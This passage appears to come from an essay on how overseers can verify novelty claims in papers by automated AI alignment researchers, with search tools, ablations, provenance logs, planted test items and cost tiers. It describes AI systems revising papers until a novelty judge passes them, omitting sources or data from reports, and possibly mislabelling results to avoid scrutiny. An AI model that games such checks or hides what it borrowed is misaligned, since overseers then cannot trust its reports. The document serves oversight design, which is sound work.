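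A second search tool is also worth paying for. In Yang and colleagues' test, any two tools shared only 6% to 34% of their results, so another tool will usually add candidates, though not always the right one. Idea2Prior took about nine minutes per search and, in a separate sample, cost about nine cents per search. Its test covered papers, and Yang and colleagues leave forum search as an open problem. For alignment research, the searcher has to check forums and company blogs separately, because some methods appear only there.

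When the searcher finds a close match, the overseer can ask the source paper's authors whether they agree. They know their own method best, and in Gupta and Pruthi's study, source authors lowered four of the experts' scores by two points or more. But authors can take weeks to answer, and those in the study never replied about a quarter of the experts' suspicions. If a company doesn't want to show an unreleased method to outsiders, it could send only the plain description of the mechanism, which is the part the authors need to judge.

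### What does the new part add?

Once the overseer knows the nearest earlier method, an experiment can show how much the AAR has added to it. The AAR's method for reducing deception, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", is a good candidate, because its main addition to existing consistency training is its matched pairs of true and false statements. The overseer would run three versions:

1. the earlier method, consistency training
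2. the AAR's method without the matched pairs
3. the AAR's full method

If the second version does as well as the third, the pairs add nothing measurable. If the full method beats both of the others, the AAR has contributed something, and the paper should present that part as new and credit earlier work for the rest.

Overseers should require that the earlier method be tuned as much as the new one. In Chen and colleagues' study, the AARs' best score for each failure came from about 150 attempts, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points above the average. An overseer who compared that score with a single run of an older method would mistake this chance difference for an improvement.

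Benchmark scores can mislead even when the lead is real. Chen and colleagues audited the behaviour of models trained with four deception methods that ranked at different places on the leaderboard. In the audit, the winning method scored 5.7 and one from the middle scored 5.4 (lower is safer), a difference well within the error. The comparison should therefore also include a test that nobody used to choose the winner.

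If each training run takes half an hour, as in that study, running the earlier method and the stripped-down version three times each would take three processor-hours, plus the time to score the models. Giving the earlier method 150 attempts of its own would take 75 processor-hours. That is practical for the few methods a company plans to use, but not for every idea. The experiment also can't reveal a hidden source, because somebody has to find the earlier method before running it.

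### Checking how the AAR got there

The best evidence for keeping provenance records comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). In that study, a language model audited the work of two AI research systems for four kinds of methodological flaw, such as reporting only the experiments that did well on the test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

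None of the four flaws was a hidden source, so the 74% doesn't measure how many borrowed ideas the logs would expose. But the logs would probably help expose borrowed ideas for the same reason they helped with the flaws. Both systems sometimes invented their own datasets, or used only part of the data they had been given, and left this out of the paper. An auditor can't find such an omission, or a source that the AAR read and did not cite, by reading the paper more carefully.

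The record should cover every search, search result, opened page and note carried between sessions, for the AAR and for any agents that wrote its survey. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates ideas and logs each step in developing them, including steps its checks rejected, along with the earlier work listed as the basis for the final proposal. They warn that this log does not prove the idea depended on those steps. An overseer should use the record to find candidate sources, then compare their mechanisms with the one the AAR proposes.

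Records of an AAR's work are easier to keep than to read. Chen and colleagues' logs were too long for a model to read in one go, so they had one model scan the logs in parts and another review whatever the first flagged. An overseer could use a similar system to list the pages that an AAR opened but did not cite. Sharing the records also means giving up some confidentiality, but if a company keeps them to itself, everyone else has to trust its account of them.

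Chen and colleagues also freeze each AAR's paper before training starts, so the AAR can't change its explanation to suit the result. An AAR that claims novelty should name, in the frozen text, the nearest earlier method it knows of and state exactly what is new, so that it can't redefine its contribution after a searcher finds a match. It should still be able to add a reference it discovers later, as a dated correction that leaves the original text in place.

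Overseers should require a log of rejected submissions because an AAR with unlimited attempts can revise a paper until the novelty judge passes it, as it could in Chen and colleagues' runs with a novelty filter. The log lets an overseer compare the accepted version with the rejected ones. If the AAR changed the description but not the code, the judge's earlier objection still applies. Mossel also wants failed attempts published, because successes alone don't show how much an AI system helped. A log of every attempt would serve both purposes and take almost no effort to keep.

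### Measuring what the evaluation misses

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, show how to test a novelty check with planted items. They had a language model disguise each of 95 recent papers in four ways, ranging from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. Each check then compared each of the 380 disguised papers with a collection of up to 20 papers that included its source.

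Liu and colleagues also ran the same disguised papers with the source removed. A check that was really recognising the source should now let the paper through. As a further test for false alarms, they used 400 AI-written ideas that contained something researchers went on to publish later. The table gives the results for their own program, ClaimNov, and for checks from three idea-generating systems:

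| Check | Rejections with the source present (of 380) | Rejections with the source removed (of 380) | Rejections of ideas that people later published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist's check | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent's check | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter is perfect if judged by the first column alone, but it rejects nearly everything. Yet the filter removed only about 1% of proposals when Gupta and Pruthi generated them with the same software, using an older model and an open search instead of a small collection. Overseers therefore can't take a check's error rates from someone else's study and have to measure them on their own papers with their own search.

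ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four contributions, compares each with similar contributions in earlier papers, and has a stronger model give a verdict based on the comparison. It achieved 97% recall in a test where the source was always among about 20 papers, so the test hardly measured its ability to search. The same model also wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts, which may have raised the recall.

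An overseer should copy the planted items from the alignment literature, including some forum posts, and the program should have to find them by its usual search. If the true recall is about 50%, planting 30 items would measure it to within about 18 percentage points, and planting 100 would measure it to within about 10. The measured recall will probably be too high, because deliberate copies of a single paper are easier to catch than real derivative work. The copies take little effort to make, but the overseer has to remove them before anyone mistakes them for real results. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for errors, in which one team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

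Human papers belong in the batch too, because Gupta and Pruthi's experts had none for comparison. Mixing human and AI-written papers, in the same format, would show whether the AI-written ones are worse. It would also show how often experts raise false alarms about human papers whose originality somebody has already checked thoroughly. Each human paper adds an hour or more of an expert's time.

A verdict of "novel" or "not novel" hides most of what a search has found. These five would be more useful:

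| Verdict | What the searcher must provide |
|---|---|
| Matches an earlier method | The source and a step-by-step comparison |
| New combination or extension | A source for each known part and a statement of what is new |
| Source not found | The places searched, the queries, and the search's recall on planted items |
| Search failed | The step that went wrong |
| New | A further reason to think no source exists, such as years of failed attempts by specialists |

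Keeping the last verdict separate guards against the mistake of turning "not found" into "new", which Mossel warns about. Yu and colleagues avoid it in their scoring by leaving out any idea for which their search returns no eligible paper, instead of giving it the highest novelty score. Technical failures need a separate verdict as well. Idea2Prior at first found only five of the ten papers with detailed descriptions, and nine after Yang and colleagues replaced runs that had broken down. Without those replacements, an overseer could have mistaken four failed searches for signs of originality.

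Finally, the overseer should group results by origin before adding them up, so that ten papers with one underlying idea don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. A simple way to do this is to label each result with the source of its idea, the data it used and the model that produced it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a more formal tool from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network, which maps how the uncertainty in one piece of evidence depends on another. They also warn that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, and labels on individual papers would miss that. Grouping takes little extra work once the source searches are done, but it can't be more accurate than those searches.

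### A batch of 200 papers

Suppose an overseer receives 200 AAR papers and runs a novelty check on all of them. Assume that 24% are derivative and that the check has a recall of 51.3%. Both figures come from Gupta and Pruthi's work with older models. The 5% false-alarm rate is purely an assumption, because their test did not measure one. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
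|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 24.6 | 23.4 | 48 |
| Original | 7.6 | 144.4 | 152 |
| Total | 32.2 | 167.8 | 200 |

The check flags about 32 papers, and three quarters of those flags are correct. Of the 168 papers it clears, about 23, or 14%, are still derivative. Passing the check lowers the chance that a paper is derivative from 24% to 14%, so the right verdict for these papers is "source not found" rather than "new".

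The overseer doesn't know these numbers in advance, but can estimate them by giving an expert 30 of the cleared papers, chosen at random. If the expert finds every hidden source, about four of the 30 will be derivative. That suggests a rate of 13% among the cleared papers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 31%. The check's recall would then be between about 32% and 80%. This range is wide, but it rules out a check that catches nearly everything.

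If the expert finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how many sources the expert can find. Under these assumptions, an expert who finds every source would have less than a 1% chance of finding nothing, so that result would be good evidence that the check works better than assumed. An expert who finds only half of the sources would find nothing about 11% of the time, so the same result would be weaker evidence. The overseer can measure the expert's recall by planting ten known copies among the 30 papers.

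Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, and at an hour per paper, examining the 30 cleared papers and the 32 flagged ones would cost about $9,300, while examining all 200 would cost $30,000. The cheaper plan would leave about 19 derivative papers undiscovered, but the overseer would at least have an estimate of how many there are.

### Is this too slow for thousands of papers?

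Applying every requirement to every paper would be far too slow. Spending an hour of expert time on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would take forty working weeks and cost about $240,000. The agents cost about $4 an hour, so the checking could easily cost more than the research.

Most of those methods never matter to anyone, however. Chen and colleagues selected one method per failure for their final tests, which makes ten. An overseer can apply the cheap requirements to everything and add the expensive ones as more comes to depend on the claim:

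| What depends on the claim | What to require |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, because the method is one of many in a search | Provenance record, frozen description, log of rejections, automatic source search |
| A team wants to use the method | Also a search for known flaws and a comparison with the nearest earlier method |
| The result counts as separate evidence that a model is safe | Also a search by a specialist and grouping by origin |
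| The result is meant to show that AARs can originate ideas | Also confirmation by source authors and records that outsiders can inspect |

An automatic search costs nine cents per paper, so searching for all 1,601 papers would cost about $150, and the searches can run in parallel. Planted items and human papers test the check as a whole, so the overseer needs only one set of them per batch.

A weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to decide which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues consider letting an agent pick a few key papers for a safety assessment, and point out that people would then have to trust the agent's choice. An overseer could take the same risk by accident if AARs label their own results as minor. An expert could review a random sample of the lowest-tier papers to check whether important claims are ending up there.

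Waiting for the source search can do harm when a method could make a deployed model safer. If the team can easily undo the change, it can test the method, start using it, and finish the search later. Overseers should wait for the search before accepting a claim that supports releasing a more powerful model, because the company may not be able to reverse the release.

### Does it punish useful small improvements?

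Liu and colleagues tried a version of ClaimNov that rejected a proposal if any of its central contributions seemed to be known already. It caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published. Most good research builds on earlier work, so a rule this strict would discourage much of the research an overseer wants.

Liu and colleagues also took 100 ideas they believed to be new and added one contribution from an earlier paper to each. A novelty checker should keep such a proposal and name the earlier paper. Si and colleagues' filter rejected all 100. The standard version of ClaimNov kept 91, but its top match was the right paper in only 25 cases. When Liu and colleagues used the top result of an ordinary keyword search instead, 67 proposals both passed and were matched to the right source, though the search covered a fixed collection that contained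 the source.

An overseer can avoid punishing small improvements by judging each contribution separately. If an AAR drops down the leaderboard whenever it admits that a method extends earlier work, training or repeated attempts will favour agents that leave the earlier work out. Overseers should therefore give a credited extension full value for whatever it improves, and penalise the agent only for failing to credit earlier work. Under that rule, the AAR's method for deception would stay in use, but its paper would need to cite the 2025 test of consistency training on the same model and include an experiment that tests whether the matched pairs make a difference.
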